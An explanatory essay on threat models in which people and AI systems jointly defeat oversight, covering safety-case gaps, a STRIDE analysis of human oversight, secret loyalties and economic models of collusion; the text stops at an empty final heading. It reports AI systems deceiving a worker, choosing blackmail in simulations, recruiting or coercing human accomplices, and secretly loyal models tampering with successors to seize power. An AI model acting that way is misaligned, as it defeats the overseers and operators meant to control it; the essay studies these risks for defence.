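# Threat models in which humans and AI systems cooperate to evade oversight

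## Human, AI and joint adversaries: the background

Organisations that build or run advanced AI systems usually plan for either a person who uses an AI system to do harm or an AI system that works against the people in charge of it. A person and an AI system can also act together, and a defence designed for only one of them may fail against both together.

Suppose an employee of a water company can log in to the software that runs the pumps, but does not understand it well enough to do damage before an alarm stops the attempt. An AI model understands that kind of software thoroughly and has no login. Neither can do the harm alone, but together they can if the employee carries out steps that the model has worked out. A security officer who assessed only what the employee could do alone, or an engineer who tested only what the model could do alone, would correctly find little to worry about.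 The harm is possible whether the employee went looking for help, the model talked the employee into it, or the employee believed all along that this was routine maintenance.

A hybrid team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system whose combined actions defeat oversight, whether or not both intend it.

### Terms

A threat model describes who might cause harm, and with what access, abilities and aims. It might begin with a dismissed contractor who still has a working password. Security engineers write threat models by a fairly settled routine, which *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out in four steps: map the system and its possible entry points, list the threats, choose countermeasures, and check that nothing important is missing. An adversary left off the list will probably be missing from the later tests too.

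Oversight means the people, rules and tools that monitor an AI system or an employee and can intervene. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, adopt four conditions for effective human oversight from earlier research. The overseer must know enough about the system, have the power to change what it does, be in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. Most debate about human oversight concerns knowledge and power. Teams of humans and AI systems put more strain on the other two conditions, because a threat can take away an overseer's control of their own actions, and a malicious recruit never intended to do the job.

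An insider is any person or system with trusted access to an organisation. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer use the word more narrowly in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. They reserve it for a person who betrays trust, but note that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". The official US definition, which Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes, covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". That wording matters for human-AI teams because some of the people in them don't know what they are part of.

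An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Red-teaming tests safeguards by having a team play the adversary. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that most red-teaming exercises end as soon as the model produces harmful content, so nobody learns what a person could have done with it. These exercises therefore don't measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI help than without it.

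"Control" in engineering usually means regulating a running system so that it does what its owner wants, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. In AI safety, a control protocol is a set of checks meant to keep an AI system safe even if the system tries to defeat them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Collusion is cooperation between parties whose job is to check each other.

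### Why misuse and misalignment are separate subjects

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the usual division of AI risks. It describes how Google DeepMind means to avoid severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which it defines here as AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper sorts the risks into four areas. In misuse, a user intentionally gets the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system did not know it would cause, and structural risks arise among many people, organisations and systems with no single one at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

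That scheme depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues interpret broadly. They count a system as knowing a reason for its harmful output if the reason lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system could never state it. This definition of misalignment includes flattery and bias as well as scheming, the covert and deliberate pursuit of a misaligned aim.

They make this division because they group routes to harm by the countermeasures each needs, and stopping a hostile person takes different measures from stopping a hostile AI system. Other bodies make much the same distinction. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with loss of control under malfunctions.

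Separating misuse from misalignment is useful first because the two call for different evidence. To assess misuse risk, a developer runs dangerous capability evaluations, which range from multiple-choice questions to trials in which volunteers attempt a hard task with the model's help. If the model does badly, the developer can argue that it would be little use to a criminal; otherwise, the developer needs safeguards and a red team to attack them. A misalignment safety case can also rest on the model's lack of capability, but in April 2025 Shah and colleagues expected that argument to stop working soon. After that, a developer has to argue that supervisors would catch the model's harmful outputs, that training gave it the right aims, or that researchers understand its internals well enough to certify it.

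The safeguards against misuse and misalignment also differ. To prevent misuse, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for users who probe for dangerous abilities, limit the riskiest functions to vetted customers, and guard the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. To address misalignment, they try to train a model with the intended aims and, in case that fails, restrict its access and monitor its output, as they would for an untrusted insider. In a misuse exercise, the red team plays a malicious outside user. In what Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation, the red team prompts or retrains the model to attempt harm and measures how far the model gets.

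Specialisation is a fair reason to separate work on preventing misalignment from work on preventing misuse. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. The two goals also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. A team working on only one problem could easily make the other worse without noticing.

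*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for AI companies on reporting the risks of models that their staff use internally. It separates autonomous AI misbehaviour, in which a model does harm "without human instigation", from the insider threat posed by employees and contractors, and calls these two "threat vectors". Each needs its own safety argument based on means, motive and opportunity, but the evidence for the two has little in common. To assess a model's motive, the guide suggests tests that offer it an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave. For an employee's motive, it suggests vetting records and past security violations. The guide also recommends giving regulators the insider-threat section in a confidential annex, because publishing the defences would help a malicious employee. This is sensible, but it means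 that the public summary covers only AI misbehaviour.

A hybrid team can draw means, motive and opportunity from different members. Delaney and colleagues' scheme handles one such case well, where an employee has motive and opportunity and the model supplies the means. The guide accordingly asks companies to measure how much more their internal models help an insider than public ones do. The scheme is less suited to the reverse case, where the model has the motive and an employee has the opportunity, because the evidence is split between the model's heading and the employee's. The guide lists persuasiveness among a model's means and defences against social engineering among the checks on insiders, but its main table of indicators has no entry that connects them.

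### What each tradition takes for granted

Misuse researchers treat the model as a tool that a developer can withhold from a person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes misuse as a case where human intent creates the risk, even though the system may work exactly as designed. Refusal training makes sense under this view, but much less sense if the model is itself inclined to help an insider, because the developer is then relying on that model to refuse.

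Misalignment researchers treat the people around the model as honest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes misalignment as occurring "despite good human intentions", and technical work relies heavily on the same assumption. Shah and colleagues base much of their approach on informed oversight, the principle that a developer could rule out misalignment by knowing everything the system knew when it produced an output and always judging correctly whether to endorse that output. But an overseer who wants the harm, or fears what will happen if they object, could know everything and still endorse the output. The same paper holds that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on a given input, whereas assessing misuse requires examining the wider setting. That may be fine as a definition, but the damage a misaligned model can do still depends on who is around it and what they are willing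 to approve.

Shah and colleagues say that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious actor to help it copy its own weights out of the company. They expect that combining the safeguards from both areas will still be productive in such cases, and they leave safeguards specific to combinations to future work.

Many safeguards designed against a human or an AI adversary alone seem likely to work against the two together. A rule that no single employee can copy the weights works the same whether the idea of copying them came from the employee, a foreign government or the model. A safeguard is most likely to fail when it relies on a party it assumes is trustworthy. Human review of a model's work adds no protection if the reviewer is the model's accomplice, a person who helps an AI system do what its operators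 forbid, knowingly or not. Shah and colleagues ask that safety arguments hold up under collusion, but they have in mind collusion between two AI systems, one of them assigned to monitor the other.

### A typology of hybrid teams

Researchers have long sorted AI risks by who causes them. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that classifies risks by whether the cause is a human or an AI, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The scheme needs a small change to cover human-AI teams, because a human and an AI can jointly cause a harm that only one of them intends. For these teams, the main questions are who intends the harm and what each member contributes.

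People mainly bring access, legitimacy and physical action. They have passwords, badges and permissions, and colleagues give the benefit of the doubt to a request from a name they recognize. Martin and Mercer consider physical action a significant difference between human and AI insiders, though they add that robots are narrowing it. Models bring knowledge, speed and persistence. They can draw on more technical material than one employee could learn, work through it quickly, and keep trying for days at little cost.

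| Who intends the harm | Type of team | The person's part | The model's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Guided insider, who takes technical direction from a model with no harmful aim of its own | Access, physical action | Knowledge, speed |
| The model | Unwitting accomplice, who thinks the task is legitimate | Legitimacy, a step only a human can take | Knowledge, including a believable story |
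| The model | Coerced accomplice, who acts under threat | Access, approval | Knowledge to use as leverage, persistence |
| Both | Willing accomplice, or a guided insider whose adviser has harmful aims too | Access, legitimacy, physical action | Knowledge, speed, persistence |
| Neither fully | Careless operator with a misdirected agent | Access granted too widely | Speed, persistence at the wrong task |

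The best-known unwitting accomplice is a worker who solved a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors, for a language model that claimed to be a blind human. The example is weaker than it sounds because, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out, a human gave the model extensive guidance during the deception, so one of the two people involved knew what was going on.

The evidence on coerced accomplices comes from simulations. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a text in which Anthropic reported testing 16 models from several developers in invented company settings. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals seemed to require it. In one experiment, the model controlled an email account and learned from the messages that an executive was having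 an affair. Because the executive was fictional, the result is evidence about whether a model will make a threat, but not about whether a real employee would give in to one. Apollo Research lists blackmail among the behaviours researchers have seen in models, but cautions that models may not behave the same way in deployment as in adversarial tests.

Bribery doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. An employee who takes money to approve a model's request may not care whether harm follows, but knows that the operators forbid it, so the row for shared intent is the closest fit. The bottom row also needs a qualification, because someone outside the team may intend the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts the harms that AI agents do by whether the operator meant well, and its good-intentions category includes agents redirected by text on a web page. In *Understanding as an Explicit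 and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) draw on the study of human insiders to reach a similar range of cases in a trial safety case for a fictional robotics firm, writing of "witting or unwitting collaboration between AI and humans".

In a real event, intent is harder to determine than what each party contributed. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, warns that a user's intent is often difficult to discern and may shift over time. An employee can be fooled at first, then grow suspicious and carry on anyway, which moves the case to a lower row of the table even though the employee's actions haven't changed. Contributions are easier to trace because logs can show whose account opened a file and which system wrote the commands. The rows for intent are probably most useful to test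 designers, who can decide in advance what each party wants.

Martin and Mercer (2025) warn in *I'm Sorry Dave* that an AI system with trusted access may do harm, especially if outsiders have subverted it. A subverted system is misaligned by Shah and colleagues' definition, because it pursues an aim its developer never intended. It is also a case of misuse, because that aim came from a person.

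## Safety cases and threat analyses

People who write safety cases usually divide one large claim into smaller ones and give each to a different team. When an event is both misuse and misalignment, somebody has to decide which team covers it. Barrett and colleagues faced this problem in August 2026 in their trial safety case for a fictional robotics firm. Their work is unusually easy to check because they put numbers on most parts of the case and wrote down their own objections to it.

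### The RobotCorp case

RobotCorp, the fictional firm, makes robots that work alongside people, for example in a car factory. Its chief executive wants the product developers to use a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and submits the changes itself. The agent runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp already has a safety case for human-written code, so the new case only has to cover the risks the agent adds.

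The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Barrett and colleagues define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They count harm over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code, including accidents that happen several years after the three months end.

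They then split the 1 in 10,000 limit equally between harm due to human malice and harm without it, so each has a limit of 1 in 20,000. They split the half without human malice equally between scheming and mistakes, and divide scheming further by how it does harm.

| Part of the claim | Limit over three months | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| All unacceptable harm | 1 in 10,000 | No derivation of the figure |
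| Harm due to human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate misuse safety case |
| Harm from the agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to another separate case |
| Scheming, through the robots' code | 1 in 40,000 | Worked out in detail, evidence still to come |
| Scheming, through the firm's other systems | None yet | Outline only |

The last two rows are inconsistent because the route through the robots' code uses the entire 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming, which leaves nothing for an agent that does harm through, say, the firm's finance systems. Barrett and colleagues note that they have not yet set the allocations between these two routes, so this is probably unfinished work rather than a mistake.

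None of the limits is an estimate of the real risk. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as an open objection to their case, and they have not yet gathered evidence that the proposed safeguards work. One team member, who examined the case from the decision-maker's side, reported understanding the derivation "not at all" and said the decision depended on it. The team eventually changed the question its case addresses to whether to pay for more safety work, and the case does not argue that the agent is safe to deploy.

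### Harms with more than one cause

Barrett and colleagues assign each scenario to exactly one branch so that they can add the limits together. A scenario with several causes goes to the branch of its dominant cause. They raise the objection, or "defeater" in safety-case terms, that nobody has tested this rule on hybrid pathways.

Barrett and colleagues give no test for deciding which cause is dominant, so two careful analysts could easily disagree about the same case. Suppose a scheming agent wants to get an unsafe change into the robots' code, and an engineer who resents the company agrees to approve it. If the dominant cause is whoever had the idea, this is a case of scheming. If it is whoever took a necessary step, the agent and the engineer qualify equally.

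Even if the analysts agreed, the scenario could still fall outside both claims because of how the claims are worded. Suppose they decide that scheming is dominant. The rule then assigns the scenario to the no-malice side, but the claim there covers only harms that arise "without human malice", and the engineer was malicious. The claim on the other side covers harms due to human malice, but one could reasonably argue that this harm was due to the agent instead.

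In the outline for RobotCorp's other systems, Barrett and colleagues sort scenarios by who initiated them. Harm that a person initiates through those systems belongs to the malice branch, and harm that the agent initiates stays under scheming. A plan that the agent started but an employee mostly carried out could therefore be classified under either branch, depending on whether the analyst applied this rule or another.

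Suppose the teams responsible for the two branches both meet their limits but consider only pure cases, with a malicious person or a faulty agent but never both. Suppose also that the joint route to harm has a chance of 1 in 25,000, a figure invented for illustration. The two branches contribute up to 5 in 100,000 each and the joint route adds 4 in 100,000. The total could reach 14 in 100,000, or about 1 in 7,100, which is 40 per cent above the target of 1 in 10,000. To make room for the joint route, each team would have to tighten its limit from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 33,000.

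The rule is also stricter than it needs to be. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, even when they overlap. If both teams count the engineer who helps the agent, the total is too high, which is a safe error. The total is too low only if neither team counts the scenario. RobotCorp only needs assurance that every scenario is in at least one branch.

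### The comparison with guidance on human insiders

Barrett and colleagues compared their case with guidance on human insiders from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and were surprised by several omissions in their case. They had not considered that the agent might be a harmful influence on employees, make a malicious employee more skilled, or open the firm's systems and data to another malicious actor.

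The case handles influence slightly better than this suggests. Reviewers first look at a change without seeing the agent's explanation of it, so that the explanation cannot sway them. But developers would deal with the agent all day in other ways, and the case does not cover how this might affect their judgement or loyalty. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) had already proposed that safety cases for AI used inside the company that develops it should treat manipulation of staff as a risk that needs its own evidence.

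The omission about skill is more damaging because it undermines an argument that the RobotCorp team borrowed from Google DeepMind for one part of its case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 could not do severe harm by scheming because it lacked both stealth and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). But an employee can supply both, since they know which colleagues check carefully and can handle anything that calls for discretion. So a model that fails both tests alone could still provide the technical knowledge for a capable team.

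Barrett and colleagues similarly regard witting and unwitting collaboration between people and AI as a further reason not to rely on the inability argument alone, and they expect to remove that argument from later versions of the safety case. They also doubt that such arguments will work for the most capable new models. They cite as evidence the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

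Insider-risk work commonly covers giving outsiders access, and NPSA's *Insider risk mitigation digital learning* lists it as a type of insider act. The RobotCorp team left it out because it counted as misuse, which belonged in the other safety case. They concede that in a real project this might mean they had focused on the wrong risks.

NPSA says that a deliberate insider needs capability, opportunity and motivation. Barrett and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent is misaligned, which avoids the question of its motivation, but the scheming branch contains no equally cautious assumption about the staff. A more consistent case would also assume that a few employees might be willing to help the agent.

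### Whether to keep the branches separate

Splitting the case is still a sensible way to start. A small team can study one adversary properly, but nobody can list every way hundreds of employees and an AI agent might work together. Barrett and colleagues had a core team of four and twelve weeks, and they could develop the route through the robots' code in detail partly because they left other branches undeveloped. Splitting also makes it clearer who is responsible for what. For example, a personnel security team can vet staff while a software team tests code.

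Some safeguards proposed for RobotCorp also work without anyone deciding who the adversary is. The robots would have physical limits that no software can override, which would contain the damage from a bad change whether the agent, an engineer or both were responsible. Two people would review each safety-relevant change, and neither could be the engineer who had prompted the agent, so a single accomplice would probably not be enough to get a bad change approved. This supports Shah and colleagues' expectation that existing safeguards will still help in mixed cases.

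The argument from clear ownership is weaker. The trial assigned the malice branch to a misuse safety case that was outside the project's scope. That is fine for a research exercise, but a company could do the same and forget that someone has to take on the misuse case. Until that case exists, nobody can check whether it covers an engineer who helps a scheming agent.

Some assumptions are not assigned to any team. In the scheming branch, Barrett and colleagues assume that the agent cannot alter the environment in which the firm checks its code, but an employee may well have permission to alter it. The software team's argument therefore depends on the honesty of employees with that permission. Employee honesty is the personnel team's subject, but that team may not know that the argument relies on it.

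The branches can also affect each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that better alignment can make misuse easier. If so, a change that lowers the risk estimate for scheming could raise the estimate for malice. RobotCorp could still add the two estimates, since the risks do not have to be independent, but both teams would have to revise their estimates after the change.

One repair is to have both teams count every joint scenario, though each would then need to understand the other's adversary. It would probably be easier to keep the two branches and add a third for joint causes, with its own owner. Three branches at 1 in 30,000 each would still add up to 1 in 10,000. The new owner could start by listing what each team assumes about the other team's adversary, then ask what would happen if each assumption were false. Showing that the joint risk was below 1 in 30,000 would be much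 harder, because nobody has good data on how often employees and AI agents do harm together.

### A threat analysis of human oversight

Ditz and colleagues avoid the problem of dominant causes by starting from what needs protection, which is human oversight. They treat it as if it were a computer application and ask what an attacker could do to each part. Their analysis assigns no probabilities to the threats, but they recommend that practitioners rate how easy each threat is to carry out and how much damage it could do.

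The analysis begins with a data flow diagram, which shows who sends what to whom, with the overseers at the centre. Users send inputs to the AI system and receive its outputs, and can report problems directly to the overseers. The AI system sends information about how it is running to the overseers, who can correct the system or shut it down. A separate IT system helps the overseers interpret this information. Management receives reports from the overseers and gives them instructions, and an external advisory board supplies guidelines.

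The diagram also has five privilege boundaries, where information passes between parties with different rights. In ordinary security work, these are rights to read data or run software. Ditz and colleagues add the right to intervene, so there is a boundary between the AI system and the overseers who can stop it. The other four are between users and the AI system, users and overseers, overseers and management, and overseers and the advisory board. Security engineers examine boundaries most closely because an attacker who crosses one can do more than before.

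The next step is to list what needs protection. Computer security standardly covers the confidentiality of information, the correctness of data and functions, and the availability of the system. Ditz and colleagues add the four conditions of effective oversight: knowledge, power, self-control and fitting intentions. Trying to corrupt an overseer's motives therefore counts as a security threat, just as trying to corrupt a database does.

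They find threats with STRIDE, an established checklist whose name comes from the initials of six categories.

| STRIDE category | What the attacker does | Conditions of effective oversight at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acts under a false identity | Self-control |
| Tampering | Maliciously changes data or a system | Knowledge |
| Repudiation | Carries out forbidden operations that poor records may not reveal | All four |
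| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | None directly |
| Denial of service | Makes a system unavailable | Knowledge, power |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond those granted | Power |

Bribery and coercion fall under repudiation, because a corrupted overseer may do forbidden things that the records don't show. Bribery defeats the condition of fitting intentions, because the overseer now wants the money more than they want to do the job properly. Coercion defeats self-control, because someone else is deciding what the overseer does, so even an overseer with excellent intentions may approve something dangerous. A malicious hire lacks fitting intentions from the first day, so colleagues have no change in behaviour to notice.

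Corrupting an overseer does not necessarily reduce their knowledge or power. A bribed overseer, for example, understands the AI system as well as before and can still intervene in it, and the attacker can now use both abilities. A corrupted overseer may therefore be more dangerous than an incompetent one, and giving overseers better training and more authority could make this particular threat worse.

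Ditz and colleagues suggest training overseers to recognise bribery and resist pressure, setting clear rules on conflicts of interest, and providing secure ways to report threats. These measures should help an honest overseer under pressure, but will probably do little about someone who took the job to cause harm. The paper mentions malicious hires when explaining the four conditions but not in the STRIDE analysis, and none of its countermeasures concerns recruitment. It describes the list of countermeasures as a minimum, so vetting would be an obvious addition.

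For human-AI teams, STRIDE has a clear advantage over RobotCorp's dominant-cause rule because it classifies threats by what the attacker does, regardless of who had the idea. An AI agent that uses an overseer's identity falls under spoofing whether it stole the password or the overseer handed it over. The analyst can therefore list the threat and choose a countermeasure without deciding who was mainly to blame.

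However, Ditz and colleagues analyze threats one at a time. They consider a scheming AI system and a bribed overseer, but not the two together. They also don't discuss an AI system that bribes or threatens its own overseer, although they accept that an AI agent could become a malicious actor. The diagram may have contributed to this gap, because it shows only technical information passing from the AI system to the overseer. Many current systems can also write messages, make requests and argue. A team adapting the diagram should probably add an arrow for these, so that analysts consider what a system might say to the person who can switch it off.

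Ditz and colleagues describe one way a human and an AI system can defeat oversight together without either intending harm. In their example, an AI system in an eye clinic reads retinal scans and suggests diagnoses and treatments. The doctors who use its suggestions also oversee it. A doctor who has made a medical error while using the system may neglect oversight, because doing it properly would expose the error. Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight run by different parties. Conflicts of interest like this are probably much more common than bribery, and a threat model that includes only malicious people would miss them.

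Management has more authority in the diagram than the overseers. Ditz and colleagues consider an attacker who impersonates a superior, but they don't consider a real superior with bad intentions. Such an executive could give overseers improper instructions, or could act much earlier, while the company is training the model.

### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. Forethought, a research organisation, gives this definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which introduces a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. The position paper calls this actor the "principal". The principal might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful person or group.

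Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales, which measure how broad the conditions are that activate the loyalty and how much freedom the model has to act on it. The conditions range from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to the model's own continuous reading of the situation, and the actions range from a single one fixed in advance to anything the model judges useful. A model that praised a company whenever a certain phrase appeared would be narrow on both scales, while a model that looked for ways to help that company in every task it performed would be broad on both and much harder to catch with a test for any single behaviour.

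People have already built models with narrow secret loyalties. According to a longer LessWrong post, also called *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen-2.5 to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic levels of access, who could test the models only from outside, failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Direct questioning never worked, even when the auditors knew the broad structure of the loyalty. This is good evidence that outside testing can miss a narrow loyalty, but it does not show how auditors would do with access to a model's internals or training data.

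Kwon and colleagues report a real case that resembles a secret loyalty, in which a deployed model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The developer, xAI, acknowledged the behaviour, said it was unintended, and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. If that explanation is right, this was not a secret loyalty by Forethought's definition, because nobody intended it. The case still shows that a deployed model can defer to one person without its developer having planned or announced it.

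*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from hidden changes, distinguishes simple political bias and triggered misbehaviour from what it calls sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model schemes for an attacker across many situations without a trigger. Such loyalties are still a prediction. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the necessary situational awareness, intelligence and agency, but might acquire these capabilities in the near future. The security incident that Barrett and colleagues cite suggests that at least situational awareness is developing quickly.

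Secret loyalties fit badly into any analysis that separates human malice from AI scheming, because a secretly loyal model, like any subverted system, involves both. Suppose that RobotCorp unknowingly bought such a model. The agent would meet the firm's definition of scheming, but the original cause would be the malice of someone who may be outside the company. The scheming branch excludes harm that involves human malice, and a misuse case might cover only people who use the agent at RobotCorp. The physical limits on the robots would still help, since they do not depend on the agent's motive.

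An employee, an outside hacker, a misaligned AI system or some combination of them might plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system. Banerjee and Aarne list states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as separate threats. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe something closer to a joint attack, in which a human supplies the motive and authority and an AI supplies the skill. In a summary of the report, they suggest that a chief executive with exclusive access to advanced AI could use its research and hacking abilities to give other systems loyalties that nobody else can detect.

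*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* outlines a scenario in which Davidson (2026) takes this further. Secretly loyal systems automate AI research and tamper with the training of their successors so that these share the loyalty. Eventually the systems act to seize power for the hidden principal. By then the principal might have had nothing to do for a long time, so an investigator looking only for someone who had recently misused the systems might find nobody.

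The human principal gives defenders some advantages. Kwon and colleagues suggest that auditors can make use of the fact that a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Auditors can list the people and organisations with the means and motive to plant a loyalty, then test whether the model favours any of them, whereas they have little idea what an accidental misaligned aim might be. The threat of prison can deter a person but not a training process. Someone who interferes with training may also leave traces in access records or in the data.

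But a secretly loyal model also has an ally from the start: its principal, who might be able to approve its requests or explain away an odd result. A model that became misaligned by accident would have to persuade, deceive or threaten people to get their help. Banerjee and Aarne recommend four lines of defence, all of which they consider underdeveloped: securing the systems on which developers build AI, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring it in use. All four would also be weaker against a principal senior enough to choose the auditors.

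An insider who uses an AI system to plant a loyalty in a model also takes a risk, because the insider has to trust that system to do the technical work and may not be able to check it. If the system is misaligned, it could plant its own aim instead, and the insider would have helped it unknowingly.

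## Models of collusion between overseer and overseen

Ditz and colleagues treat bribery as a security threat, but they do not work out how large a bribe would have to be or what an employer could pay to outbid it. Economists have studied both questions since the 1980s. Much of their work builds on a model that Jean Tirole published in 1986. It has three parties: a principal who is in charge, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who gathers information about the agent for the principal. (In economics, "principal" means an employer or other authority, not the hidden beneficiary of a secret loyalty.)

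### Tirole's three-party model

Suppose the principal is a landowner, the agent is a builder and the supervisor is a site inspector. Foundations cost 100 more on soft ground, and only the builder knows for certain whether the ground is soft. A builder who finds firm ground can therefore gain 100 by calling it soft. The inspector sometimes obtains a soil test that proves the ground is firm. The inspector can hide this test but cannot forge one, and the builder knows whether the inspector has it.

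If the builder and the inspector could not make a deal, the landowner could pay the inspector a flat salary. The inspector would gain nothing by hiding the test and might as well hand it over. A flat salary stops working once the builder can pay the inspector to hide the test. The model also assumes that both parties keep their secret deal, even though no court would enforce it.

### The reward condition

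Let B be the agent's gain from concealment, which is 100 here. The builder will offer at most B, because a larger bribe would cost more than the secret is worth. Some of the value of a bribe is usually lost on the way, so let k be the share that reaches the supervisor. The builder's best offer is then worth k × B to the inspector. If the landowner pays a reward R for handing over the test, the inspector does at least as well by reporting whenever

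R ≥ k × B

If k is 0.6, the builder's 100 is worth only 60 to the inspector, so a reward of 60 is enough. If k is 0.9, the reward has to be 90. Anything that makes bribery harder therefore reduces the reward the landowner has to pay.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, derived this condition for a government agency that oversees a monopoly on behalf of Congress. They measured the loss by how much the firm must spend to give the agency a dollar of benefit, which would be $1.67 when k is 0.6 and $1.11 when k is 0.9. The loss arises partly from the risk of prosecution, and also because officials prefer money to entertainment of the same value and some dislike betraying the public.

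The landowner pays the reward only when the inspector has a test to hand over. If that happens in one inspection out of ten, a reward of 60 costs an average of 6 per inspection, and the landowner could try to recover this by lowering the inspector's salary. But most people dislike an uncertain income and would want extra pay for accepting it.

The landowner could also reduce B. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an efficient firm profits by posing as an inefficient one, and Congress responds partly by shrinking that profit, which it does by giving firms that appear inefficient less reason to cut their costs. Those firms then make less effort, produce less and charge more. Nobody pays bribes in this solution, so an investigator would find none, even though the threat of bribery has made the whole industry less efficient. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is probably to narrow its permissions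 so that it gains less from any one hidden action, which would also make it less useful.

Laffont and Tirole found that two groups can help each other without sharing an aim. When they added local residents who suffer from the firm's pollution to their model, the residents also gained from keeping Congress uninformed, because an uninformed Congress settles for lower output. The better organised the residents were, the more profit the firm made. Laffont and Tirole call the two groups "objective accomplices". The doctor in Ditz and colleagues' eye clinic, who neglects oversight to hide a medical error, could be this kind of accomplice to an AI system that also has something to hide.

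### When tolerating collusion is cheaper

In some versions of the theory, a principal never does better by tolerating collusion. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies people who each privately know what a shared project is worth to them, and whose valuations are correlated. The principal can reach a fully efficient decision by comparing their reports if they cannot collude, but has to accept some inefficiency if they can coordinate those reports. The principal still loses nothing by considering only schemes that give the participants no reason to collude.

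Tolerating bribery can be cheaper than preventing it when some inspectors are honest anyway. Suppose 95 per cent of inspectors would never take a bribe, but the landowner cannot tell which ones. To deter the other 5 per cent, the landowner must pay a reward of 60 to everyone who hands over a test. If each test is worth V to the landowner, paying the reward secures every test at a net value of V − 60. Without the reward, the landowner gets 95 per cent of the tests, for an average value of 0.95 × V. The reward is worth paying only if V is more than 1,200, or 1,800 if k is 0.9. This assumes that the landowner cannot recover the cost through lower salaries.

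On these invented figures, the landowner loses only 100 when an inspector hides a test, and so should tolerate the occasional bribe. But an employer whose inspectors look for faults that could kill someone should probably pay the reward. Tirole made the general point in 1992 that when some supervisors are more scrupulous than others, a principal may do best to allow collusion by those who are most expensive to deter.

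Laffont and Tirole describe another case, in which a bribe is a cheaper way to pay an official than taxes are. They put the cost of raising public money in the United States at about 30 cents per dollar. If an interest group could give the agency a dollar's worth of benefit for less than $1.30 (a k above about 0.77), letting the group pay might be efficient. They thought this unlikely in developed economies.

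Che, Huang and Zhang (2019) analysed a supervisor who may wrongly conclude that a hard-working employee was lazy. The employee can then bribe the supervisor to correct the error. This reduces the risk of unfair punishment, so the principal can pay employees less for bearing that risk, but it also makes laziness more attractive. In reviews of AI systems, an open appeals process for mistaken findings would probably bring much of the same benefit without teaching reviewers to take bribes.

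A principal may also tolerate collusion because it can't stick to a contract. In *Collusion and Renegotiation in a Principal-Supervisor-Agent Relationship*, a contract designed to prevent collusion is inefficient once signed, so all the parties may want to change it. If they can, the best contract sometimes necessarily leads to collusion. A company that sets strict review rules and then relaxes them before every deadline may have a similar problem.

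### When the agent is an AI system

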